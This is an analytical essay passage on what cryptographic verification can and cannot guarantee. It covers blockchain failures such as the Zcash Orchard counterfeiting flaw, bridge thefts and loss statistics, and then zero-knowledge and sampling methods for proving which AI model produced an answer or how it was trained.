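Zcash's newer shielded pool, Orchard, opened in May 2022 with a gap of this kind. Its circuit left part of one calculation unconstrained, so a payer could use false inputs and still pass the check. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired by the group Shielded Labs to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May 2026 using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. On a private test network, his exploit created unlimited undetectable coins. Developers deployed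 an emergency fix within days. Zcash's price fell 31 per cent after the disclosure (The Block, *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*, 2026).

Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, partly because some of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years. That is some evidence that thieves missed it too, but also that review by the best cryptographers is not enough. To their credit, Wilcox and colleagues proposed a new pool that would let people check the supply rather than rely on the team's judgement.

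The new pool, Ironwood, opened in late July. Orchard then held about 3.66 million coins, worth $1.7 billion, and owners could only take coins out, through the turnstile. Galaxy Research's *Zcash Ironwood upgrade* reports that about 11 per cent had moved within two days. Owners have a reason to hurry, because if Orchard contains counterfeits, the last people to leave will bear the loss. But moving early gives them less privacy, because there are fewer other users to hide among.

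ZODL, one of the development groups, explains in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* that some coins in Orchard are permanently inaccessible. Orchard therefore won't empty, so it can't meet the test proposed by Galaxy Research, whose parent company may own some of the assets it writes about. Galaxy argues that if Orchard empties without an excess, this will prove that nobody used the flaw. Suppose people deposited 100 coins and have since lost the keys to 15, and a thief forged 10. Everyone who can withdraw, including the thief, will take out 95 in total, and the turnstile won't block any of it because the limit is 100. The turnstile limits the total that can leave Orchard, so the supply outside is sound, but it can't show that every coin that left was genuine.

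The developers also tried to rule out further gaps by *formal verification*, which means writing a mathematical proof about the software and having a computer check it. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* describes a one-week review that included verifying the whole circuit in the proof-checking language Lean. The auditors report high confidence that the circuit matches Zcash's specification, but warn that finding no problems in an area doesn't guarantee that it has none. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the specification itself is correct. The 2019 flaw was in a published paper, and software that followed the paper exactly would have had the same flaw.

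A sound proof is also useless if nobody checks it. *Security Disclosure*, by Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, reports that a bug in one of Zcash's node programs had made it skip checking the proofs for the currency's oldest pool, which still held about 25,000 coins. A researcher using AI found this bug too. The developers could say without qualification that nobody had exploited it, presumably because the proofs were still on the blockchain and could be checked afterwards.

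Smart contracts that don't use zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem with reviews. Auditors had examined Balancer, an exchange run by smart contracts, before thieves drained it in November 2025. A clean audit shows that competent people looked and found nothing serious. That lowers the risk, but it doesn't give users anything they can verify for themselves.

### Trusted hardware

A chip can offer some of the same assurances as a zero-knowledge proof, usually with much less computation. It can also hide a program's data from the owner of the machine, which an ordinary blockchain can't do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now come from infrastructure that uses trusted computing. Companies also use such chips to protect AI models and their users' data.

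The chip signs its attestations with a key that should never leave it, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. Someone who extracts the key can sign a false attestation on an ordinary computer. The signature will pass verification, just as the forged report did at KelpDAO's bridge.

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on attestation, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require access to the machine itself, so a remote attacker would need help from someone on site. That requirement is a reasonable defence for a cloud company that guards its buildings and wants to protect customers from one another, but a poor one for a network that lets strangers run the machines at home. Each machine's owner has all the access an attacker needs, and attestation was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the owner.

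Adding machines can increase the risk of a leak. Suppose 50 operators all store the same secret inside their chips, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of extracting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. One dishonest operator is enough to make this arrangement unsafe, whereas a setup ceremony is safe as long as one participant is honest. A repair can't make the data secret again once somebody has copied them.

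The damage from a compromised chip depends on what else the system checks. If an Ethereum block builder defeated the protection on its own chip, it might read other people's pending transactions and trade ahead of them. It still couldn't create ether, because every full node checks the finished block against the rules. A bridge that released money based only on an attestation would have no second check.

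### Do AI models help thieves or developers?

AI models found the symmetry in HAWK and helped to find both of the Zcash flaws of 2026. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* gives two more examples. In February the company Octane disclosed that its AI had found a bug in Nethermind, one of Ethereum's node programs, that could have stopped about 38 per cent of validators from building blocks on their own machines. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. In a paper from January 2026, an AI agent that writes attacks succeeded against 63 per cent of the smart contracts in a benchmark. That figure covers only attacks, not repairs, and models have improved a good deal since January.

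Developers can search their code for flaws before they release it, when there is nothing yet to steal. The Orchard code, though, had been public for four years, and anyone with the new model could have started looking on the same day as Hornby. His deep knowledge of Zcash and his own software for directing the model probably gave him a lead. Wilcox and colleagues also credit AI tools available only to security researchers who report what they find. Such a restriction helps until thieves get equally good models. One commenter on their post asked what would happen if a North Korean hacker with the next model found the next flaw first.

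Thieves and defenders also have different incentives. Suppose a search costs $100,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to take $50 million from a contract. The average return to a thief is $500,000, so the search is worth paying for. It is worth just as much to the people whose money is in the contract, but they are scattered and mostly can't read code. The developers may lose only their reputation if the money is stolen. Old contracts that nobody can change, or that nobody is paid to maintain, are most at risk, because a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw may have no way to fix it.

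For new code with enough funding, AI probably favours the defenders. A thief needs only one flaw, but a formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Such proofs used to take too long to write for most projects. Zcash's developers say that AI has cut the work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). A computer can check the finished proof, but Cryptography Engineering cautions that its value depends on the wording of the theorem, which often takes a human expert to check.

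## Does the record count against verification, or against systems that skipped it?

Critics and defenders of blockchains mostly agree about what happened at FTX, Bybit and KelpDAO, but disagree about whether such losses show that verification can't replace trust or only that people didn't verify.

### The case that people took shortcuts

In November 2025 Vitalik Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner published the *Trustless Manifesto*, which argues that developers brought trusted companies back without meaning to, through a series of convenient choices such as a default hosted node or a short list of approved services to forward transactions. Each choice looked harmless, but eventually users could no longer do without the companies.

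The manifesto sets three laws for designers. "No critical secrets" means that no step may depend on private information held by only one party, unless that party is the user. "No indispensable intermediaries" means that anyone who follows the rules must be able, in practice, to replace the people who forward, carry out or vouch for transactions. "No unverifiable outcomes" means that anyone must be able to reproduce and check every change to the record from public data.

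The three admit that trustlessness requires duplicated work and more complicated software, that open systems attract spam, and that decisions take longer when nobody can act alone. This helps their argument because it explains why developers keep taking shortcuts. Customers notice a cheaper and faster service at once, but they may not notice the extra risk for years.

Single points of failure are common. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024) describes a tool that searched 244,424 contracts for them and found at least one in 33.7 per cent. An example is a contract that lets one signature create new tokens. The percentage gives an abandoned token the same weight as an exchange with billions of dollars, so it is a poor guide to how much money is at risk. KelpDAO is better evidence, because its single verifier was an indispensable intermediary.

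The DAO is a problem for the manifesto because it seems to have met all three laws. Its code was public, it depended on no secret, and any node could reproduce the result. The laws limit who can interfere with a program, but they don't ensure that the program does what its users want.

### Confidence machines

*Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) distinguishes trust from confidence, drawing on the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens. Trust means knowingly taking a chance on someone, as people do with the seller when they buy a used car instead of a new one. Confidence means expecting something to work, without thinking about the alternatives, because it follows predictable rules or has always worked.

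On this view, blockchains produce confidence. Anyone who understands Bitcoin's rules can predict how many coins the next block will create without an opinion of the miner. But the prediction holds only if the people who run and govern the network behave well. De Filippi and her colleagues name core developers, regulators, coin holders and other users, and large businesses such as mining pools and exchanges. Users have to trust a great many strangers, though each only a little.

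The US standards agency NIST had already published a similar list in 2018. Under the heading "No Trust", Yaga and colleagues explain that users still rely on:

- sound cryptography
- smart contracts without loopholes
- developers who keep bugs to a minimum
- most participants not colluding in secret
- other people's nodes to treat transactions fairly, if they don't run a full node

Each of these has since failed or nearly failed somewhere. But the list doesn't include companies that hold customers' coins, and the largest theft on record was from one of them.

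The idea of confidence explains some behaviour that the manifesto treats as convenience. The web page Bybit's signers used had always been right, so they didn't see it as a risk or weigh up whether to trust it. The theory also predicts that people will notice their dependence on others mainly in emergencies. De Filippi and colleagues describe the mining pools' response to Bitcoin's 2013 split as, in effect, a 51 per cent attack. The description is apt because the pools used the same power an attacker would, though with most users' approval.

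Still, the theory doesn't establish how much confidence a system deserves. The paper states that nobody had ever hacked Bitcoin's protocol as support for confidence in it, but this overlooks the exploit that created 184 billion coins in 2010. Much the same account would apply to a lift, whose passengers feel confident because they can rely on engineers and inspectors they never meet. This reliance on other people is a good reason to drop the word "trustless", but the systems still need to be inspected.

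### Schneier's objection and a reply

In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) argues that verification is a poor substitute for most of what trust does, and that blockchains often make matters worse. He lists four things that lead people to behave well: morals, reputation, institutions such as the law, and security technology. A bank has all of them, including a reputation to protect, regulators to answer to, and a vault. A blockchain shifts some of this work to cryptography, software, computers and networks, any of which may be a single point of failure. Few people can audit code, and someone who loses a password or falls victim to a bug has no recourse.

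The claim that victims have "no recourse" now looks too strong. Binance repaid its customers, and Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO. But companies and communities made those decisions, which supports Schneier's broader claim that people will always need to govern a blockchain from outside its rules. Recovery also varies widely. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) reports losses of $1.32 billion in the first half of 2026. Victims recovered or companies froze only $115 million of that, or 9 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent after the Binance theft.

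BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier Is Right About Blockchain's Biggest Flaw* (2019), published the day after Schneier's essay, concedes that human judgement will remain necessary, but answers with Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine. A vending machine depends on regulators, suppliers and repairers, some of whom refund customers when it jams. The machine is still useful because most sales need no shopkeeper. A contract could likewise handle routine transactions and leave the exceptions to people.

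The vending machine analogy is a good answer to the claim that blockchains are useless, but a vending machine holds a few hundred dollars and The DAO held $150 million, so the analogy works best for contracts that limit how much anyone can lose. The article also treated failures at exchanges as early troubles of a new technology that people would learn to prevent, like bank robberies in the past, but the Binance theft seven years later suggests otherwise.

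Even some cryptocurrency investors agree with Schneier about the word "trustless". Haseeb Qureshi, who later defended Arbitrum's freeze, argued in *Why Bitcoin is not trustless* that cryptocurrencies spread trust among more parties without eliminating it. He thought Bitcoin required far more trust than the dollar, but he invested anyway because he expected good engineering to earn that trust over time.

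### Where each case failed

*Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) sorts 48 attacks by the assumption the attacker violated, and separately by the part of the bridge where the attack happened. The table below applies a simpler version of this scheme to the main cases so far. "Inside" means nodes applied the rules and still accepted a harmful result. "Edge" covers outside facts and companies that hold coins. "Power to change" means control over the code or the rules.

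| Case | Where it failed | Could an available check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's 184 billion coins | Inside | Yes, a correct test of the total |
| The DAO | Inside | Yes, closer study of the code |
| Ethereum Classic's majority attacks | Inside | No, the replacement blocks were valid |
| Zcash's Orchard pool | Inside | Perhaps, at great expense |
| Mango Markets | Edge | No, the reported prices were real |
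| Polymarket's minerals question | Edge | No, people had to interpret the question |
| KelpDAO | Edge | Yes, a full node on the other chain |
| FTX | Edge | In part, a proof of what it owed customers |
| Binance | Edge | Not by customers, though a second approval might have stopped it |
| Bybit | Power to change | Yes, separate software to read the transaction |
| Drift | Power to change | Probably, closer reading of what the signatures allowed |
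| Steem | Power to change | No, the votes were valid |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Bybit theft began at the edge, with a false description on a screen, but the signers who approved it gave the thieves control of the wallet's program.

The manifesto's explanation fits Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO well. Together they lost about $2.1 billion, and in each case someone could have checked data that would have revealed the problem. The explanation doesn't fit Mango Markets or Steem, where there was nothing false for a check to detect. The "yes" answers for The DAO and for Bitcoin in 2010 rely heavily on hindsight, since a flaw is much easier to find once people know it exists.

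### What the loss figures show

Several security firms publish counts of thefts by cause, but they also sell protection against theft and define their categories differently. *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (The Block, 2026) reports totals for the first half of 2026 ranging from $935 million, for attacks on decentralised finance alone, to more than $1 billion. CertiK's higher figure includes phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or access.

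The firms agree that flaws in code cause most incidents, while most of the money is lost in a few attacks on the people and computers that control it. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) attributes $2.2 billion of losses in 2025, or 76 per cent of the total, to attacks on keys, wallets, privileged access and similar infrastructure. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) gives the same percentage for the first half of 2026. Flaws in code accounted for 125 of the 207 hacks in that period, and the median hack of any kind cost only $219,000.

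The next table adds figures from Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), CertiK, and the data company CoinGecko, as reported in dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks*.

| Count | Keys, access or infrastructure | Flaws in code |
|---|---|---|
| Hacken, April to June 2026 | $675 million in 21 incidents | $88 million in 44 |
| CertiK, January to June 2026 | $445 million in 33 incidents | $152 million in 204 |
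| CoinGecko, January 2025 to July 2026 | More than $1.8 billion in 9 incidents | $777 million in 135 |

The same few thefts dominate all of these counts, so the counts are not independent evidence. Without Bybit, the infrastructure share in TRM's 2025 figures falls from 76 per cent to about half. Without Drift and KelpDAO, the share for early 2026 falls to about 41 per cent. One theft can also make up nearly all of a month's losses. Binance accounted for 97.4 per cent of the October 2026 losses in a tally reported in EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026).

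The figures for November include a theft that didn't start on a blockchain. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports that CertiK attributed $207.6 million of the month's $268.2 million to compromised wallets. But $133 million of the total came from an attack on the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which described unauthorised transfers from its own bank account. All the other categories together total only $60.6 million, so the $133 million must have been counted under compromised wallets. Without it, the wallets' share falls from 77 to 55 per cent.

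False data seems to be a minor cause only because of how the firms sort the cases. Hacken attributes $1.4 million, or 0.2 per cent of losses in the second quarter of 2026, to manipulated prices. It counts KelpDAO as a failure of access and operations, although the thieves succeeded by feeding a verifier false data. Counting KelpDAO as false data would raise that category to about $293 million, or 38 per cent. CertiK's categories are confusing too. It names KelpDAO and Drift as the main causes of its $445 million in wallet losses, but the two lost $576 million between them, so the category can't include both in full.

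The Binance theft doesn't fit the label "stolen keys" either, as Security Buzz notes in the title of *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026). It is safer to say that most of the stolen money left with valid authorisation, which the thieves got by deceiving people or taking over their computers. Failures in the cryptography itself account for very little of the loss. This partly supports Schneier, who included computers and networks among the things users have to trust.

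Bridges have a more mixed record. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) covers 72 hacks between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. At a bridge called Ronin, the contract correctly released money on five of nine signatures, but the attacker had five of the keys. At Wormhole, all the keys were safe, but a bug in the signature check let the attacker create tokens without valid signatures. Across the 72 hacks, stolen signing keys cost about $1.1 billion, false reports $318 million, and stolen or misused administrative keys $176 million. Together these are less than half of the losses, so other weaknesses, including bugs like Wormhole's, matter a good deal.

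Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion as Attacks Outrun Audits* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of the platforms in CoinGecko's count had undergone an outside audit, and that these platforms accounted for 88 per cent of the money lost. This doesn't show that audits failed, because large platforms are both more likely to pay for audits and more attractive to thieves, and the figures leave out audited platforms that nobody robbed. Only about 11 per cent of the incidents involved flaws in code that the auditors had agreed to examine. Most of the rest happened where no auditor had looked, which fits the manifesto's explanation better than Schneier's.

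### What held

Bitcoin's limit on new coins has held since August 2010. Nobody used the 2018 bug to break it, even though bitcoins were worth a lot of money.

Bitcoin's record against double spending is also good, apart from the $10,000 case in 2013. This is weaker evidence for verification, because that record depends on miners having too much to lose from an attack. Smaller coins with the same kind of checks have suffered majority attacks.

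Schneier asks whether blockchains change the system of trust or just shift it around. Bitcoin changed it for the supply of coins. People used to rely on an issuer's restraint, and now they can count the coins themselves. They still depend on developers to write the software correctly, but a developer who wanted to create extra coins would have to change the code publicly and persuade other people to run it.

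### Can anything refute the claim?

After any theft, a defender can reply, often correctly, that the part that failed was never trustless. But if defenders redefine "trustless" after every failure to exclude whatever went wrong, no evidence could count against their position, because they would be claiming only that correct checks work when people carry them out correctly.

The claim becomes testable if designers state in advance what users can verify and what they must take on trust. Nakamoto did this fairly well in the paper that proposed Bitcoin. Nakamoto wrote that nodes would reject invalid payments, but in 2010 they accepted one, and exchanges and oracles can't be blamed for that failure. Orchard failed a similar test, because its proofs were supposed to rule out counterfeit coins and didn't.

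The manifesto's laws can also be tested, because Buterin and his co-authors published them five months before the KelpDAO theft. That theft supports the laws, since the bridge lost its money because it broke one of them. A theft from a system that obeys all three should count against the idea that the laws are enough to keep users safe. The DAO theft would already be such a case if the laws had existed in 2016.

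Critics can make the opposite mistake of counting every exchange failure, and every remaining dependence on people, against verification. No technology could pass that test. Mt. Gox and FTX were exchanges that asked customers to trust them, and Bitcoin's inventor wanted to make such companies unnecessary.

Much of the dispute is about whether to judge the protocol alone or everything people use with it. Schneier insists on judging the whole system, which is right for somebody deciding where to keep their savings. An engineer who wants to reuse a technique elsewhere has more reason to ask whether the checks worked where people ran them. They mostly did, with serious exceptions in the code.

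But defenders of verification can't blame every skipped check on someone else. A design is defective if using it safely is so expensive or awkward that nearly everyone predictably avoids doing so. People would say the same of a saw guard that made the saw so hard to use that most carpenters removed it.

### A fair comparison

A better test would ask whether designs with fewer trusted parties lost less money, or just had less money to lose. For each design, researchers could calculate

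annual loss rate = money stolen / (average value held × years in use)

Suppose two bridges each run for two years. One relies on five signers, holds $10 billion and loses $200 million. The other checks proofs with a light client, holds $100 million and loses $4 million. The second loses far less money, but it loses 2 per cent of its holdings a year, while the first loses 1 per cent.

Even this rate could mislead, because thieves put more effort into richer targets. Researchers should therefore compare designs of similar size and age, and classify them by their trusted parties before looking at the losses. They should also include designs that nobody has robbed, though a clean record may not mean much because thefts are rare. If 20 light-client bridges each ran for two years without a theft, the true risk could still be as high as 7.5 per cent a year for each bridge. At that rate, there would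 be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no thefts in 40 bridge-years.

The existing evidence tends to favour systems with fewer trusted parties, but it is weak. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025), a study of bridges, finds that decentralised designs with simple verification tend to be more secure, and that centralised or very complex ones have had the largest failures. This could partly reflect popularity, since the largest failures happen where there is the most money. Spreading control among many parties isn't always enough. White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, describes an attacker producing a valid signature on a service that needs 100 of its 150 validators to sign a transaction.

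Chainalysis found that thefts from decentralised finance stayed low in 2025 even as the amount of money there recovered, which was encouraging, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Then thefts from Drift and KelpDAO pushed losses in the second quarter of 2026 to $751 million, the highest in Hacken's figures since the start of 2024. Both count as decentralised finance, yet each depended on a few people or a single company, so that label is a poor guide to how many parties users had to trust.

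The comparison should also include accidents, because counting only thefts would make holding one's own keys look safer than it is. People who hold their own keys rely on fewer parties than customers of an exchange do, but even by Chainalysis' lower estimate from 2017, owners had lost access to more than four times as many bitcoins as Mt. Gox failed to find. Many owners probably lost their keys when the coins were worth very little, so the number of coins exaggerates the financial loss.

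## What can cryptography prove about an AI system today?

Like customers of an exchange, people who use an AI model over the internet see only the result of computation done on the company's machines. A provider could save money by quietly switching to a smaller model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service between the developer and the user could do the same, and that an attacker could tamper with the answer on its way to the user. Users can't reliably detect a switch from the answers, because the substitute model may also write good ones.

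The hope is that a developer could prove which model gave an answer, or how it trained the model, without revealing its secrets, mainly the training data and the *weights* (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model).

In April 2020, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors set out an early version of this programme in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They thought published principles were not enough and wanted AI companies to make claims that outsiders could check. Many of their proposals were institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for finding safety flaws, but they also recommended security features for AI chips.

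*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) extends the idea to treaties. If the United States and China agreed on limits to AI, each could show that it was complying without revealing its secrets. Both sides can read an inspection program in advance and confirm that it will output only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever he sees. Harack's argument relies mostly on trusted hardware, not on zero-knowledge proofs.

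### Proving one answer, step by step

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it multiplies long lists of numbers by its weights, layer after layer, with other mathematical functions in between. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a zero-knowledge proof covers all these calculations.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. It does this once for each model, and every later proof refers to that commitment.

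The prover's software then turns the computation into equations. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which chips round after each operation. Such numbers are awkward to handle in a proof, so most systems first convert the weights and intermediate values to whole numbers.

Most of the work in a model is matrix multiplication, where each result is a sum of products. A method called *sumcheck* lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up all the terms. Suppose the weights are 2 and 3 and the inputs are 4 and 5, so the correct sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The prover describes the weights by the line 2 + x, which equals 2 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 1, and the inputs by the line 4 + x. Multiplying the two lines gives

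g(x) = (2 + x)(4 + x) = 8 + 6x + x²

The prover sends g to the verifier, who checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and works out that g(10) = 168. The prover has to use the commitments to show the values of the two lines at 10, which are 12 and 14. Their product is 168, which matches g(10).

A prover who claimed that the sum was 24 would have to send a different formula, such as 8 + 7x + x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. At 10 this formula gives 178, while the committed numbers still give 168. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes only if the verifier chooses one of those points. In some systems, the number of points to choose from is about 77 digits long.

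Sumcheck is useful for long sums because each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds. In a finished proof, random masking hides the weights. A hash function usually replaces the verifier's random choices, which is the technique Khovratovich and his colleagues attacked in 2025.

Other steps, such as exponentials and square roots, are inefficient to write as equations. The designers instead prepare a table of every valid input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. A function with a 16-bit input needs a table with 65,536 rows.

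### What the proof certifies

Let θ stand for the weights, x for the input and y for the output. A valid proof certifies that the prover knows some θ that matches the published commitment and for which

f(θ, x) = y

where f is the stated procedure for running the model. In other words, these weights gave this output on this input. The proof doesn't show that the answer is true or that the model is safe.

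The procedure f may also differ slightly from the one the provider normally runs. Allen and colleagues warn that converting the model to whole numbers can change its output. A provider that wants to prove its answers must therefore either serve the converted model or accept that the proved answer may differ from the one the user received.

Randomness also complicates the proof, because language models usually choose each token partly by chance. If the proof leaves the random numbers unspecified, a provider could generate a hundred answers, pick the one it likes, and give a valid proof that the model produced it. Deriving the random numbers from a public seed or committing to them in advance prevents this.

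Most systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. Some can also hide the architecture, but this usually requires more computation to produce the proof.

### What a proof costs

Anyone can check a proof in milliseconds or seconds. Producing one takes far longer, partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value in the computation.

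Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text of 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are much faster. The figures for the first three systems in the table come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that such results are not directly comparable because the hardware, rounding and level of security differ.

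| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 chip |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | Ordinary server processor |
| Attestable (vendor's figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 chip |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 chip |

Attestable, an Israeli start-up, has raised $20 million, according to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its test figure comes from its own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company called its results "alpha", limited texts to about 16,000 tokens and did not name its proof system. By 12 August 2026 it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test.

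Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. This is a little less impressive than it looks, since Maverick uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for any one token. It is still a big advance on zkLLM, and Anthropic has published the code, so others can test it.

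Proving an answer with FlashProve costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing an ordinary answer, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. An answer that costs one cent to produce would cost 70 to 95 cents to prove. Few people would pay that for help with an email, though a bank might pay it for a decision about a large loan. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, introduces the release as "intermediate progress", which seems about right.

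Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes longer to prove. A system called VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps that took four minutes in total to run would take nearly three days to prove. VeriLoRA works only for a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

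Part of the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the text. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at the shorter length and 54.6 seconds at the longer one. Provers can save time by combining openings of the same weights, but this helps less with long texts. Memory is also a limit, because one fine-tuning step with a 13-billion-parameter model needed more than a 40-gigabyte chip could hold.

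### Cheaper ways to check

Trusted hardware avoids most of this work. Nvidia's H100 chip has a confidential mode that encrypts and isolates the model's code and data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the server's main processor needs protection too, because it handles the user's text and the weights in readable form before the H100 processes them. Users still have to trust the manufacturers, and trust that nobody with access to the machine has extracted its keys.

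Another method is to have a second provider repeat the computation. If the results differ, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating all of it. Each provider commits to a record of its steps, and the referee compares their states at the halfway point. If the states match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a trillion steps to one in about 40 rounds, and the referee can carry out that single step itself. Only one of the providers has to be honest, but both need the model's weights, so the method doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep them secret.

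Two honest providers can also get slightly different results, because rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Some systems prevent this by forcing every machine to add in the same order. Allen and colleagues describe a system called TAO that instead accepts small differences within limits set in advance. That lets providers use different chips, but limits that are too loose would let through small deliberate changes.

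A third approach is to check a random sample of a computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, several of whom work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, propose a way to do this in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The provider commits to all of a model's intermediate values. The verifier then picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the numbers along those paths. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

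The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The method relies on the observation that models that behave differently also have different intermediate values, so it works best against a provider that secretly runs another model. A provider that invents the intermediate values is harder to catch. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of faking them on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model. All three failed, but a cleverer attack might succeed. They suggest using the method where a provider answers many queries and faces penalties if caught. They also offer a separate method that compares two competing servers.

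### Checking 300 answers

A user or regulator can also sample whole answers and demand a full proof only for those. The probabilities are calculated as they were for customers checking a proof of reserves. If 1 per cent of the answers are false, 300 random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are false, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the provider gives. For a provider that answers a million questions a day, proving 300 of them at 95 times the normal cost would add less than 3 per cent to its computing bill.

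The provider must commit to each answer before it learns which ones it has to prove. Otherwise, it could behave honestly only on the answers that will be checked. Even with this commitment, sampling is much better at catching a provider that cheats thousands of customers to save money than one that deceives a single important customer. If one answer in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

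### Proving how a model was trained

Training a leading model involves a huge number of steps on thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training roughly 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design with an estimated overhead of only 2 to 10 per cent. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, while outside devices record the traffic between machines so that the developer can't invent a run.

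The auditor then chooses which steps to inspect and which entries to check in their results. The developer reloads the stored weights, reruns each chosen step and proves that the selected entries follow from the committed inputs. Unlike the earlier systems, this one would cover the floating-point operations that the chips actually performed. It would also keep the architecture private.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from not having to prove everything. If at least 1 per cent of the entries in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries will miss the error with a probability of about 10^−20. But this applies only to the results that the auditor inspects. If a developer falsifies 100 steps out of a million and the auditor inspects 300 at random, the auditor will miss all the false ones about 97 per cent of the time. The 500,000-fold estimate and the new one therefore apply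 to different guarantees.

The new estimate also rests on small tests. Its largest item is the overhead of making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, so that a rerun matches exactly. In the tests, this was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model used for the cost estimate, on 16,384 chips. One common way of dividing a model among chips would add more overhead until somebody writes special software for it, because the existing options lose 64 to 89 per cent of the communication bandwidth. The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent excludes the cost of generating the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

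If the design works, regulators could use it to enforce limits on computation. The developer would commit to a maximum in advance, and each proof would add to a running total and show that the total was still below the maximum. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but regulators currently rely on the developer's own figures.

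The design doesn't yet cover several methods that matter for the strongest models. These include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards after its initial training. The design also doesn't cover training across several data centres or traffic between chips inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these could be added without a redesign.

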